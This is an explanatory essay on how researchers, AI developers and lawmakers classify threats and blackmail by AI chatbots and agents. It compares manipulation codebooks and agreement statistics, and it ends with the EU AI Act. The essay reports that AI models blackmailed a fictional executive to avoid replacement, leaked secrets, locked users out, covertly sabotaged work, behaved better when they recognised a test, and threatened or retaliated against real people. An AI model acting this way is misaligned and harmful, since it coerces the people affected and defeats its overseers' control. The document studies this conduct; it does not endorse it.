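| Message | Wang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Contro and colleagues | Yue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
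| "I will be cold to you if you cancel" | No clear label | Pressure and Coercion | Emotional Blackmail | Emotional Blackmail |
| "We will send your partner your spending history" | No clear label | Pressure and Coercion | Fear Enhancement or Emotional Blackmail | Emotional Blackmail, by the definition |
| The hint | Intimidation | Pressure and Coercion or Fear-mongering | Fear Enhancement | Emotional Blackmail |
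| The guilt trip | Accusation | Guilt Tripping | Guilt-Tripping | Emotional Blackmail, by the scoring rule |

These codebooks cover emotional blackmail most clearly. Two name it, and PersuSafety includes it under a broader label. They also cover veiled threats fairly well, though sometimes under a label for fear that doesn't distinguish them from exaggerated warnings.

Open blackmail fits less well. ChatbotManip requires the threatened consequences to be interpersonal. An annotator could argue that exposing someone's spending to their partner is interpersonal, or that it falls under "other forms of punishment", but the definition also mentions sulking and withdrawn friendship, which suggest something much milder. The film study's definition excludes open threats if "veiled" is read strictly, although students who saw a character openly threaten another may have chosen Intimidation anyway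 because nothing else was closer. Only PersuSafety's label mentions threats without limiting them to a particular kind, and it combines them with ordinary pressure.

None of the codebooks' labels separates trivial threats from serious ones. CogManip comes closest, since its scores reflect how strongly a tactic affects the user, but a forceful guilt trip could get the same 8 out of 10 as a threat to reveal someone's secrets. No label records whether the chatbot could carry out its threats.

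As in the Google DeepMind study, most scenarios gave the models little to threaten people with, so low scores are weak evidence about how a system with access to a user's private data would behave.

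## How do the counts change when threats are moved in or out?

Counting threats as manipulation often changes a published manipulation rate only slightly, because many conversations that contain a threat also contain another manipulation tactic and are already counted. Even a small change can reverse the order of two models, though, and the size of the change is a poor measure of how serious the threats were.

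### A worked count

In an invented example, annotators read 1,000 conversations with a budgeting app's chatbot. They find guilt trips, false claims or other manipulative tactics in 120 conversations and threats in 30, with 18 containing both. If threats don't count as manipulation, the manipulation rate is 12.0%. If they do, 120 + 30 − 18 = 132 conversations are manipulative, and the rate is 13.2%.

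Threats occurred in 3% of conversations, but counting them as manipulation raised the manipulation rate by only 1.2 percentage points. A reader who saw only the rates with and without threats could tell that 12 conversations contained a threat and no other tactic, but not how many contained a threat at all, which could be anywhere from 12 to 132.

The rate without threats also depends on how researchers count the 18 conversations that contain both threats and other tactics. The 12.0% includes them because their other tactics still count as manipulation. But researchers who think that nothing can be both manipulation and coercion might give each conversation a single label, with coercion taking priority. This would remove those 18 from the manipulation category and lower the rate to 10.2%.

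### When two models change places

Suppose researchers test two models on 1,000 conversations each, again with invented results.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with other tactics | 100 | 108 |
| Conversations with threats only | 12 | 0 |
| Rate without threats | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Rate with threats | 11.2% | 10.8% |

Model A looks better than Model B if threats don't count and worse if they do, because A's 12 extra conversations with threats outnumber B's 8 extra conversations with other tactics.

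Neither ranking is strong evidence that the models differ, because the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. The threats are much stronger evidence. If both models were equally likely to make them, the chance of all 12 coming from the same model would be about 1 in 2,000. The clearest difference between the models is therefore in how often they make threats, which neither overall rate shows.

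Only threats that occur without other tactics affect the order. If model B had also threatened 40 users, but always alongside a guilt trip or a false claim, its rate would still be 10.8% whether or not threats count. When they count, B would look better than A despite threatening more than three times as many people as A did.

Real rankings can be just as close. In CogManip, Yue and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four models with the highest manipulation scores, so treating one tactic differently might easily reorder them. Those four did differ significantly from each of the other nine. Emotional blackmail added less than a point to the average total, so dropping it probably wouldn't move many models between the two groups.

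### What totals do to a rare, grave act

A yes-or-no count gives a guilt trip the same weight as a threat to expose someone's secrets. Suppose an update to the budgeting app's chatbot removes guilt trips from 12 conversations and adds blackmail to 12 others. The manipulation rate stays the same if threats count as manipulation. If they don't, it falls by 1.2 points and the company can report an improvement.

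Scoring each tactic's strength should help, but adding up the scores removes much of the benefit. CogManip's scale reserves 9 and 10 for highly deceptive or controlling behaviour that deprives the user of all autonomy, and 1 to 3 for weak signs of a tactic. A conversation with only one extreme threat could therefore total 10 points, while one with four weak tactics at 3 points each would total 12.

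Averaging makes the effect of threats on the score even smaller. If 30 conversations in 1,000 each gained 10 points from a threat, the model's average total would rise by 0.3. The average was already above 26.5 in three of CogManip's five types of scenario, so the increase there would be about 1%.

Yue and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They suggest that risk may depend less on how often a pattern of tactics appears than on whether it includes high-impact ones, and they recommend prioritising rare but harmful tactics. However, they still compare models mainly by their totals. Researchers could give threats a larger weight, but the ranking would then depend on the weight they chose.

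Reporting severe cases separately is simpler. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who's in Charge?*, where they graded 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude by their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality was the most common severe kind, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. An average could easily hide cases this rare, but they still matter because people use chatbots so much. If a chatbot had a million conversations a day and made a serious threat in one of every 10,000, it would make serious threats in 100 conversations a day.

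### Agreement on a rare label

Reporting threats separately only helps if annotators can recognise them consistently, and agreement is hard to measure for a rare label. Suppose two annotators check 100 conversations for threats. Both see a threat in the same 2 conversations, each alone sees a threat in 2 others, and neither sees a threat in the remaining 94.

Their raw agreement is 96%. But each annotator says "threat" 4% of the time, so two people marking at random at that rate would agree on 0.04² + 0.96² = 92.32% of conversations. The usual correction for chance is *Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen rather than the philosopher discussed earlier. Here it gives:

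(0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) ≈ 0.48

Kappa can be low even when annotators agree about nearly everything, which many researchers dislike. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media comments, kappa was zero on tasks where one annotator gave the same answer every time, although raw agreement was high. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) presents an alternative, *AC1*, as more stable.

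AC1 assumes that annotators are sure about most conversations and flip a coin on the rest. It estimates how often they are guessing from how evenly they use "yes" and "no". When "yes" is rare, the estimate is low and there is little chance agreement to subtract, in this case 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0768. The result is:

(0.96 − 0.0768) / (1 − 0.0768) ≈ 0.96

The same 100 conversations therefore produce a mediocre score on one measure and an excellent one on the other. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue that the excellent score is misleading. They point out that 0.0768 is also how often two annotators marking at random would disagree, so it is an odd number to subtract from their agreement.

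Because threats are so rare, AC1 can be high even when annotators never agree on one. If two annotators each marked 4% of conversations at random, their AC1 would be about 0.92. If each marked 4 of the 100 conversations and they never picked the same one, it would still be 0.91. An AC1 of 0.96 is therefore only halfway between never agreeing on a threat and always agreeing.

But with so few threats, a single conversation can change kappa a lot. Kappa would have been 0.65 if the annotators had agreed on one more of the disputed conversations, and 0.26 if they had disagreed about one of the two they both marked. A study would need many more than 100 conversations to measure agreement on threats with much precision.

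In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) argue that neither measure is always right. Aircraft engineers who leave most boxes on a defect checklist unticked may be agreeing that the defects are absent, which is important information. The same is true of annotators who looked carefully for threats and found none, but not of annotators who never really considered the label. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main measure in advance and reporting results for each label.

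An older remedy is to report agreement on "yes" and "no" separately. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, attribute it to Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein. In the example, the second annotator agrees 50% of the time when the first sees a threat and 98% of the time when the first sees none, whichever annotator is counted as first. These two figures are easier to understand than either kappa or AC1, and they show that the difficulty is in recognising threats.

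Annotator disagreement also affects the threat rate itself, which is 2% if both annotators must see a threat for it to count and 6% if one is enough. This 4-point difference is larger than the 1.2-point change in the manipulation rate from adding threats in the first example.

#### The two figures for emotional blackmail

In ChatbotManip, annotators' agreement on emotional blackmail was 0.24 by Krippendorff's alpha and 0.76 by AC1. If both figures came from yes-or-no answers, they would imply that annotators applied the label to about 14% of conversations and agreed on about 82%. When one annotator saw emotional blackmail, a second would have agreed only about 35% of the time.

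On that reading, the AC1 of 0.76 is not very reassuring, since random marking at the same rate would give 0.68. Vach and Gerke describe two raters who each say "yes" 90% of the time and disagree as often as that rate allows, yet still get an AC1 of 0.76. The result would be the same if they each said "yes" 10% of the time.

The rarity of the label may not explain the whole gap. For gaslighting, Contro and colleagues report a higher alpha (0.38) than AC1 (0.24), which shouldn't happen if both were calculated from the same yes-or-no answers. The annotators rated each tactic on a seven-point scale, so at least one of the measures probably used those ratings. One might then count a 5 and a 6 as near agreement and the other as disagreement. The estimates of 14% and 35% are therefore rough, but the low alpha is still a reason for caution about any count of emotional blackmail based on these labels.

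An overall agreement score for a codebook wouldn't reveal this problem. In a small example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators look for 31 kinds of bias in news sentences and never use 20 of the labels. The overall AC1 is 0.90 with all 31 labels and 0.65 without the unused ones, while a measure similar to kappa is 0.23 in both cases. Adding a threat label that annotators hardly ever used could therefore raise a codebook's overall AC1, even if they disagreed about most of the threats they found.

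### Users who give in without changing their minds

Some studies also measure a tactic's effect on the user, and the measure they choose can make threats look harmless. CogManip's resistance index, for example, depends on changes in how users think, not on surface signs such as a softer attitude. As worded, the index could count a user who kept paying purely out of fear as resistant.

Other parts of the scoring work against this. The lowest score is for complete capitulation, which fits someone who gives in to blackmail. A user who takes the threat seriously will also see cancelling as riskier, so a judge might record a changed perception of risk, which counts as an effect of manipulation. That would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the user's reasoning was faulty, because a sincere threat does make cancelling riskier. Two careful judges could therefore give the same blackmail victim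 very different scores.

Suppose the budgeting app's chatbot threatens 100 users with exposure and falsely tells another 100 that the paid plan saves people $200 a year. Forty of the threatened users renew, though none of them thinks better of the plan. Twenty-five of the users who were lied to believe the claim and renew. Researchers who surveyed users on whether the plan was now worth the money would find that the threat had no effect, while researchers who counted renewals would find that it worked better than the lie.

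Renewals alone don't identify coerced compliance either, because some users might stay after an accurate reminder of what the plan includes. Researchers would also need to know what users believed and why they acted. They could ask whether the user would still have stayed if the chatbot had withdrawn the threat. This is close to Nozick's condition that avoiding the threatened consequence must be part of the person's reason. Researchers can easily ask a simulated user this question, but chat logs rarely contain the answer.

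Outcome measures also miss threats that fail, such as when a user cancels despite a blackmail threat. Akbulut and colleagues address the same problem for manipulation by distinguishing *process harm*, which comes from the attempt itself, from *outcome harm*, which depends on what happens to the person.

Sharma and colleagues call people disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The third condition could cover threats, since it can apply to someone whose beliefs are entirely accurate. But the study measured it by looking for users who handed over value-laden decisions to the AI, for instance by sending romantic messages it had written for them, and a blackmailed user hasn't handed over a decision in this way.

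They also hold that people can be empowered in very constrained situations, including prison. A user who sees the threat clearly and decides that privacy is worth the subscription fee might therefore not count as disempowered. London and Heidari's test would handle this case better because it compares people's options before and after the interaction.

User ratings would be a particularly poor substitute. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Users would presumably be less pleased with an open threat, but a chatbot could get a high rating by threatening to turn cold if they didn't give it one.

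### Four ways to design the codebook

Researchers can count threats as manipulation, put them in a separate category at the same level, leave them out, or record the features of each message without first deciding what to call it. The table applies these four designs to the first example, assuming that researchers publish only totals for the first three.

| Design | What researchers publish | What a later researcher can work out | What stays unknown |
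|---|---|---|---|
| Threats inside manipulation | 132 manipulative conversations | The rate with threats (13.2%) | The rate without threats, and how many threats there were |
| Sibling category | 120 with other tactics, 30 with threats | Both separate rates | The combined rate, which could be 12% to 15% |
| Exclusion | 120 manipulative conversations | The rate without threats (12.0%) | Everything about threats |
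| Separate marks | Mechanism, openness and severity for each tactic in each conversation | All the rates above, and rates under other definitions | Anything the text doesn't show, such as whether a threat is a bluff |

Publishing the labels for each conversation would remove much of the uncertainty in the first two designs. If threats are a sibling category, reporting that 18 conversations contained both would be enough. If annotators had to choose one category per conversation, the published numbers would be 102 and 30. A later researcher could add these to get 132, but couldn't recover the 120.

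For the first design, conversation-level labels help only if threats have their own label. CogManip's "Emotional Blackmail" category also covers guilt, so nobody could calculate a rate for threats alone, even with every score. Counts are hardest to adjust when threats were excluded, because someone would have to reread the conversations.

Under the fourth design, *mechanism* means how the message is supposed to work, *openness* means how plainly it reveals the pressure, and *severity* means how bad the threatened or likely harm would be. Annotators might mark some of the messages discussed earlier like this:

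| Message | Mechanism | Openness | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will send your partner your spending history" | Threat | Stated | High |
| A remark that partners are often surprised by each other's spending | Threat | Implied | High |
| "I will be cold to you", to a user who doesn't care | Threat | Stated | Trivial |
| "I will be cold to you", to a user with nobody else | Threat | Stated | Possibly high |
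| The guilt trip about the hard-working team | Guilt | Pressure visible, motive perhaps hidden | Low |

Researchers who disagree about manipulation could then use the same data. Suppose 20 of the 30 threats were mild and 10 were serious, and 12 of the mild ones occurred alongside other tactics. Someone who thinks mild threats are manipulation and serious ones are coercion would count 120 + 20 − 12 = 128 conversations as manipulative, or 12.8%, and report the 10 serious threats as coercion. Someone who thinks manipulation has to be hidden would drop the open threats and also any conversation whose only tactic was an open guilt trip. This would require annotators to have marked openness for every tactic, not just for threats.

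The main objection to finer coding is that it takes more time and reduces agreement between annotators. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) notes that the level of detail in an annotation task and an imbalance between labels can both affect agreement scores. ChatbotManip fits this pattern, with an alpha of 0.61 for whether a conversation was manipulative at all and lower values for each of the seven specific tactics. Splitting emotional blackmail by openness and severity would leave even fewer examples of each kind.

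The extra time needn't be a serious problem. If each additional mark takes 20 seconds, two annotators who each add two marks to every one of the 1,000 conversations would need about 22 hours in total. Limiting this to one pair of marks for each of the 132 conversations that contained a tactic or a threat would reduce the total to about three hours.

Lower agreement is a more serious concern, but some of the disagreement was already there, hidden by the coarse label. If one annotator ticks "emotional blackmail" because of a guilt trip and another because of a threat, they agree on the label but not on what the chatbot did. Researchers can also merge fine labels afterwards, whereas splitting a coarse label means going back to the text. Once the labels are merged, a dispute over whether a threat was mild or serious wouldn't affect the total number of threats.

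Severity is probably the hardest of the three to mark consistently, because it depends on the user's circumstances. Annotators could instead record what the chatbot threatened to take away, such as warmth, money or privacy, and leave later researchers to decide how serious each loss is. If that is too much work, they could publish a yes-or-no mark for threats alongside each conversation's manipulation label, which would be enough to recalculate the rate with or without threats.

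## How are threats made by AI agents classified?

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions such as sending emails, editing files or running code. Blackmail by such agents became widely known in 2025, when Anthropic published tests in which its models threatened to expose a fictional employee's affair. Anthropic classifies this behaviour as misalignment, which roughly means the system pursued goals its developers or users didn't intend. Other researchers classify it by how it influences the target, and they disagree about whether threats count as manipulation.

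### What access adds

A chatbot without tools can carry out only a few threats, such as turning cold or ending the conversation. If the budgeting app's chatbot can only write, someone else would have to send the spending history to the user's partner. An agent that manages the user's inbox might know who the partner is and be able to email them the history itself. The user would have good reason to believe it could, having granted the access. Agents like that were much less common in 2024, when El-Sayed and colleagues called coercive AI largely hypothetical.

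However, an agent that knows a secret may be unable to reveal it. If a person has to approve every outgoing email, for example, the agent may have no way to expose what it knows about the user's spending. The agent also has to be running to carry out its threat, which is a problem if it threatens to retaliate for its own shutdown.

On the pressure approach to coercion, an AI's tools matter only if they affect what the target believes. A chatbot that convinces a user it can email their partner puts the same pressure on the user as an agent that can. On Anderson's enforcement approach, the agent has a power that the chatbot only pretends to have, so the chatbot is like the robber with the imitation handgun. Such bluffs would probably work more often if agents with real access began to carry out their threats.

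Access also lets an agent force people to do things without threatening them. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how the company tested the model, describes what it calls "high-agency behavior". Researchers put the model in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it command-line access and told it to take initiative. It frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending bulk emails to journalists and the police. Anderson could count the lockout as coercion, like handcuffing a suspect, but Nozick would not, because the agent doesn't tell the users what will happen if they refuse.

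### Anthropic's blackmail tests

In another group of tests in the same system card, Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The researchers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable but sharing Claude's values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

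Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The 84% rate therefore comes from a situation built to produce blackmail, and is very weak evidence of how often the model would blackmail people in ordinary work.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published later in 2025, extended the tests to 16 models from several developers. Each model oversaw the email of a fictional company, where an executive who was having an affair planned to replace it that day. In one version, the researchers told the model to serve American interests, while the company and the replacement system had a more global outlook. In another, they gave it no particular goal, and the replacement had the same priorities as the model. These are the blackmail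 rates for six of the models, each out of 100 runs:

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% |

The blackmail rates of 84% in the system card and 96% in the later study come from different situations. In the system card, the replacement shared the model's values, so the closest match is the 86% in the second column, and chance could easily explain a gap of two points. The 96% comes from adding a conflict over goals, which took GPT-4.1 from almost no blackmail to blackmail in most runs. When there was neither a conflict nor a planned replacement, none of the models blackmailed anyone.

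#### Open threats, hints and disclosures

Claude Opus 4's message to the executive listed who would receive evidence of the affair and then offered terms: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." This is ordinary blackmail. In the fictional scenario, the affair was real and the agent could send the emails, so it could make the threat without saying anything false. The executive didn't exist, so nobody could give in to the threat, and a theorist who thinks coercion has to succeed would call it attempted coercion.

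An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, was less direct in a demonstration where it controlled a computer. It emailed the executive asking to discuss the decision privately and mentioned information that could affect "personal outcomes". In its written reasoning, the model noted that the message hinted at the affair without an explicit threat and kept "plausible deniability". This email is a better candidate for manipulation than Opus 4's blunt one if, as Whitfield thinks, manipulation depends on deniable intentions.

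The reasoning also provides evidence of the email's purpose, which chat logs usually do not. An annotator who saw only the email might have read it as an awkward request for a meeting. The evidence is imperfect because, as Anthropic cautions, a model's stated reasoning may not match the process that produced its behaviour.

In some other runs, the models revealed the affair without first threatening to. Sonnet 3.6 once emailed the executive's wife, posing as an automated company alert. Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole company, reasoning that this could damage the executive's credibility and perhaps stop the replacement. Anthropic rightly does not describe these as blackmail, since neither email demanded anything, and a victim has no reason to meet a blackmailer's demands once everyone knows the secret.

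The message to the wife was partly deception, while the one to the company was closer to an attempt to disable an opponent. Anderson might put the company message in the same category as the blackmail, but people who define coercion by its effect on the target's choices would separate the two. A model that never made a threat would have a blackmail rate of zero, even if it revealed secrets in every run.

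### Why blackmail is filed under misalignment

The system card reports the blackmail under the heading "Opportunistic blackmail", in a part of the alignment assessment that covers deception, hidden goals and self-preservation. The later study groups blackmail with leaking confidential documents as "agentic misalignment". It compares both to an *insider threat*, a security term for a trusted employee who turns against the organisation. Neither document classifies the blackmail as manipulation.

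The word "threat" has several meanings here. An insider threat is a source of danger, and so is the plan to replace the model, which Anthropic calls a "threat to the model". The executive doesn't threaten the model in the philosophers' sense, because the plan comes with no demand. Only the models write threats in that sense, so a search of these documents for the word would mostly find other uses.

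Anthropic's headings classify an act by whose purpose it served. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates *harmful compliance*, in which a model follows a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it acts on a motivation of its own against the user's instructions. The same blackmail message from the budgeting company's chatbot to a customer who cancels would be harmful compliance if the company had told the chatbot to send it, and agentic misalignment if the chatbot had sent it against the company's instructions.

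Conversely, one category can cover very different mechanisms. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on an experiment it had objected to, and in 11 of 20 runs it secretly changed the experiment or the code behind it. This covert sabotage involves no threat, but it is classified as agentic misalignment, as is open blackmail.

That grouping makes sense for a developer, because both behaviours suggest that the agent might act against the people it works for, and the same training might reduce both. It is less useful to someone who wants to know how often models make threats. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a 2026 post about such training, reports one set of results as an average of three tests, which cover blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A model with an average of 15% might have blackmailed people in 45% of the runs of the blackmail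 test and done neither of the other things, or it might never have blackmailed anyone.

The "insider" comparison also raises the question of intention, since definitions of both threats and coercion refer to what the speaker is trying to do. A commentary from LawAI calls the simulated blackmail extortion and argues that the models acted with something like a guilty mind. It claims only that goals and incentives best explain the models' behaviour, not that the models have true intentions or experiences. Carroll and colleagues treat intent in much the same way. This notion of intent is enough to distinguish blackmail from a menacing sentence that a model produced by accident, but it leaves open the question of blame.

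#### What Anthropic reported in 2026

Anthropic reports that, as of 2026, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on its agentic misalignment evaluation, meaning that none of them blackmailed anyone in the test.

This is good evidence that training changed how the models respond to these scenarios, but weaker evidence about real situations. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the Haiku 4.5 system card, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results from an expanded version of the tests because the model often remarked that it was probably being evaluated, and Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour there to be representative.

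In an earlier experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. A model may therefore score well partly because it recognises the scenario.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses "harmful manipulation" as the name of a risk threshold for influence campaigns. The relevant test, which appears under agentic safety among the tests of malicious use, measures how well a version of the model without safeguards can run such a campaign against simulated people. Anthropic judged the result inconclusive, partly because the test had become too easy to separate strong models. Harmful behaviour on the model's own initiative, which would include blackmail, is covered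 in the alignment assessment instead. That assessment reports that monitoring of the company's internal use found no overtly malicious actions.

### When the target is an AI

Research taxonomies classify threats more directly, though not always in the same way. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) classifies coercion by threats or blackmail as a kind of manipulation that works through negative incentives.

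Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, study how AI agents influence each other and treat coercion as a category of its own. They have no category called manipulation, and define their three kinds of influence by how each one shapes the target's decision:

- **Persuasion** supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning, so that it comes to prefer the requested action.
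- **Deception** introduces false information into the target's picture of the facts.
- **Coercion** changes the incentives attached to the target's options by threatening and imposing costs, and the target acts to avoid or reduce those costs.

The first category, persuasion, includes framings and social pressure as well as rational persuasion, so a guilt trip between agents would probably count, as would honest argument. A bluff could count as both deception and coercion. Smith and colleagues accept such overlaps, noting that deception and coercion could together create the illusion that the target has no way out. In their experiments, coercion was harder to elicit than persuasion or deception, and its effects were generally smaller and less consistent than those of deception.

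A threat has to be of something bad for the target. Smith and colleagues argue that one AI agent can threaten another, even if the target doesn't experience anything as bad, because agents have "functional dependencies". These are the tasks they have to complete, the tools they need and the scores that measure their performance, and another agent can interfere with all of them. For example, a scheduling agent that has to book a meeting by noon will do worse at its task if a second agent blocks its access to the calendar.

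Nozick's conditions for coercion can accommodate this fairly easily, because they require that the threatened consequence make refusing less desirable to the target, but not that the target suffer. People already speak of criminals extorting companies, which don't feel anything either. But a company consists of people who can be hurt, whereas the scheduling agent may have only an objective. If so, the threat still counts as a threat, but any reason to object to it probably has to be the loss to people who depend on the agent, such as the person who misses the meeting.

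Intimidation is harder to extend in this way because it works by fear. A message designed to frighten people may change an agent's behaviour without frightening it, because people in the agent's training data tended to comply with such messages. The agent would be responding to the wording rather than to the threatened consequence. This would be closer to a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules, and Smith and colleagues set jailbreaks aside as a separate subject.

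Researchers could tell the two apart by sending the same threatening words to an agent that has been reliably informed that the sender can't carry out the threat. An agent that was weighing the consequences should stop complying, while one that was reacting to the wording might still comply. This test applies Nozick's condition about the target's reasons to AI agents. The condition may be easier to check in AI systems than in people, because researchers can run the same agent many times and change only one fact.

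The enforcement approach needs less information about the target's reasons. If one agent can revoke another's access to a file, it has power over that agent, whatever the other agent experiences. This approach also covers cases where the first agent revokes access without saying anything. Smith and colleagues' definition of coercion covers these cases less clearly because it mentions both threatening and imposing costs.

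### Threats, retaliation and insults

The blackmail tests were fictional, but real people have also received hostile messages from AI systems. The best-known early cases involved the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany who had published the chatbot's confidential instructions, posted screenshots of its replies. In one, it told him "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". In another, it said if he provoked it, it could report him to the authorities, expose his personal information and ruin his chances of getting a job or a degree.

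These replies are threats because they describe harm that the chatbot would cause and set a condition, although "don't provoke me" is a vague one. The chatbot could find out who von Hagen was by searching the web, but it could not publish his details or contact an employer. On the pressure approach, it would have coerced him if he had backed off because he believed it. On the enforcement approach, it had almost no power to carry out its threats. The same chatbot told another user, who had disagreed with it about what year it was, that they had not been a good user. That remark was only an insult, because it set no condition and announced no harm.

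An incident in February 2026 is harder to classify. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent submitted a request to make a small improvement to the code, and Shambaugh closed it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, in which it accused him of prejudice.

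In this account, the post attacking Shambaugh came after the rejection, which makes it retaliation rather than a threat. A person who is threatened can still avoid the harm, but the post was already public when Shambaugh learned of it. The post was also insulting, but an insult need not be punishment for something the person did.

Lynch and colleagues go further and say that the agent published the post to coerce Shambaugh into reversing the decision. This could be right, because retaliation can also put pressure on someone. If the agent would take the post down or stop attacking him once he accepted the code, he had a reason to give in. That would resemble the proposal from the app that already leaks everyone's spending, which Frankfurt's test treats as a threat. But this interpretation depends on Shambaugh having some reason to think giving in would help. Otherwise, the post only punished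 him for his decision.

Other maintainers who read about the case might also hesitate before rejecting an agent's code. If the agent intended that effect, the post was intimidation without a stated threat, aimed at people it didn't address.

Shambaugh also reports, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the news site Ars Technica attributed quotations to him and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. This misrepresentation harmed him, but there's no sign that anyone was using it to change what he did, so it was neither manipulation nor coercion.

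The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes another case from 2026, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test of their hacking abilities. The agents had access to the open internet, and the institute had turned off some of their safety filters. Scientific American reports that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real software project, created fake online identities and tried to pressure one maintainer into approving malicious code. Most philosophers would call this manipulation, because it combined trickery with pressure. It would also involve attempted coercion if any of the fake identities threatened the maintainer, but pressure from several apparent strangers can work without a threat.

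| Act | Mechanism | Could the target still avoid the harm by complying? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4's message to the executive | Open threat (blackmail) | Yes |
| Sonnet 3.6's request for a private talk | Veiled threat | Yes |
| Sonnet 3.6's email to the executive's wife | Disclosure and deception | No |
| Bing's warning not to provoke it | Open threat, with little power behind it | Yes, if there was any |
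| Bing's remark about a bad user | Insult | There was no demand |
| The blog post about Shambaugh | Retaliation, perhaps also pressure | Only if the agent would have withdrawn the post or stopped |
| The fake identities | Deception and pressure | Depends on what they said |

Classifying a threat by its mechanism doesn't identify who was responsible. According to a copy of Shambaugh's account on the Longterm Wiki, the person who ran the matplotlib agent came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment. This person had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing, and left the agent running for six days after the attack without explaining why. The agent's post can be classified as retaliation based only on what it said and what had happened before, but whether it was misalignment or harmful compliance depends on what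 the operator had told the agent to do.

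## How do laws and AI risk policies sort threats and manipulation?

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, but it is unclear whether the ban covers an open threat. EU consumer law covers threats by businesses and classifies them as aggressive rather than misleading practices. The risk policies for the most capable models are more likely to treat blackmail by a model as a loss of control than as manipulation, and they may not cover threats to ordinary customers.

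### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies only if four conditions all hold:

- someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
- the objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have;
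- this causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The article doesn't mention threats or coercion, and the Act doesn't define manipulative techniques. The European Commission's 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* do, though they aren't binding, as the German regulator's page *Prohibited practices* notes. They count a technique as purposefully manipulative if its design or objective aim is to influence, alter or control people's behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy and free choice. The budgeting app's threat to send a user's spending history to their partner seems to fit this definition.

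Several other passages support including threats. The Commission says the ban can protect people who know that something is influencing them but can't control or resist it. It describes material distortion as involving "a degree of coercion, manipulation, or deception" that goes beyond lawful persuasion. It also counts some dark patterns as manipulative or deceptive techniques, including ones that coerce users of online platforms.

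On the other side, the Commission describes the influence that Article 5(1)(a) targets as primarily covert, and wants all the Act's bans read narrowly because they carry the highest fines. The requirement about informed decisions is a bigger obstacle to covering threats. According to the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowing the available options and the risks and benefits of each, and a user who faces a sincere threat can know all of this. The Commission partly avoids this problem by interpreting the requirement as a reduced ability to make "informed and autonomous decisions", but the article itself says only "informed".

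The ban applies more easily if the company is bluffing, because the chatbot has then given the user false information about what will happen. The definition of fear appeals in Google DeepMind's 2026 manipulation study also covers empty threats more easily than sincere ones.

Commentators also differ on whether Article 5 covers open threats. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the article is aimed at AI that subtly manipulates people without their noticing, which would leave out open threats. PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* quotes Antunes, who lists coercion, described as psychological pressure, among the kinds of influence that may violate the article. The Commission's remark about people who can't resist supports Antunes, but only for threats that are hard to resist. Covering only those threats nearly reverses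 Kligman and Culver's view, which would classify them as coercion rather than manipulation.

Under the guidelines, authorities judging whether people could resist an influence should normally consider an average member of the group that the system targets, but they can consider a particular person if the influence is highly personalised. A companion chatbot's threat to turn cold could therefore count as irresistible for a lonely user even if most subscribers would ignore it.

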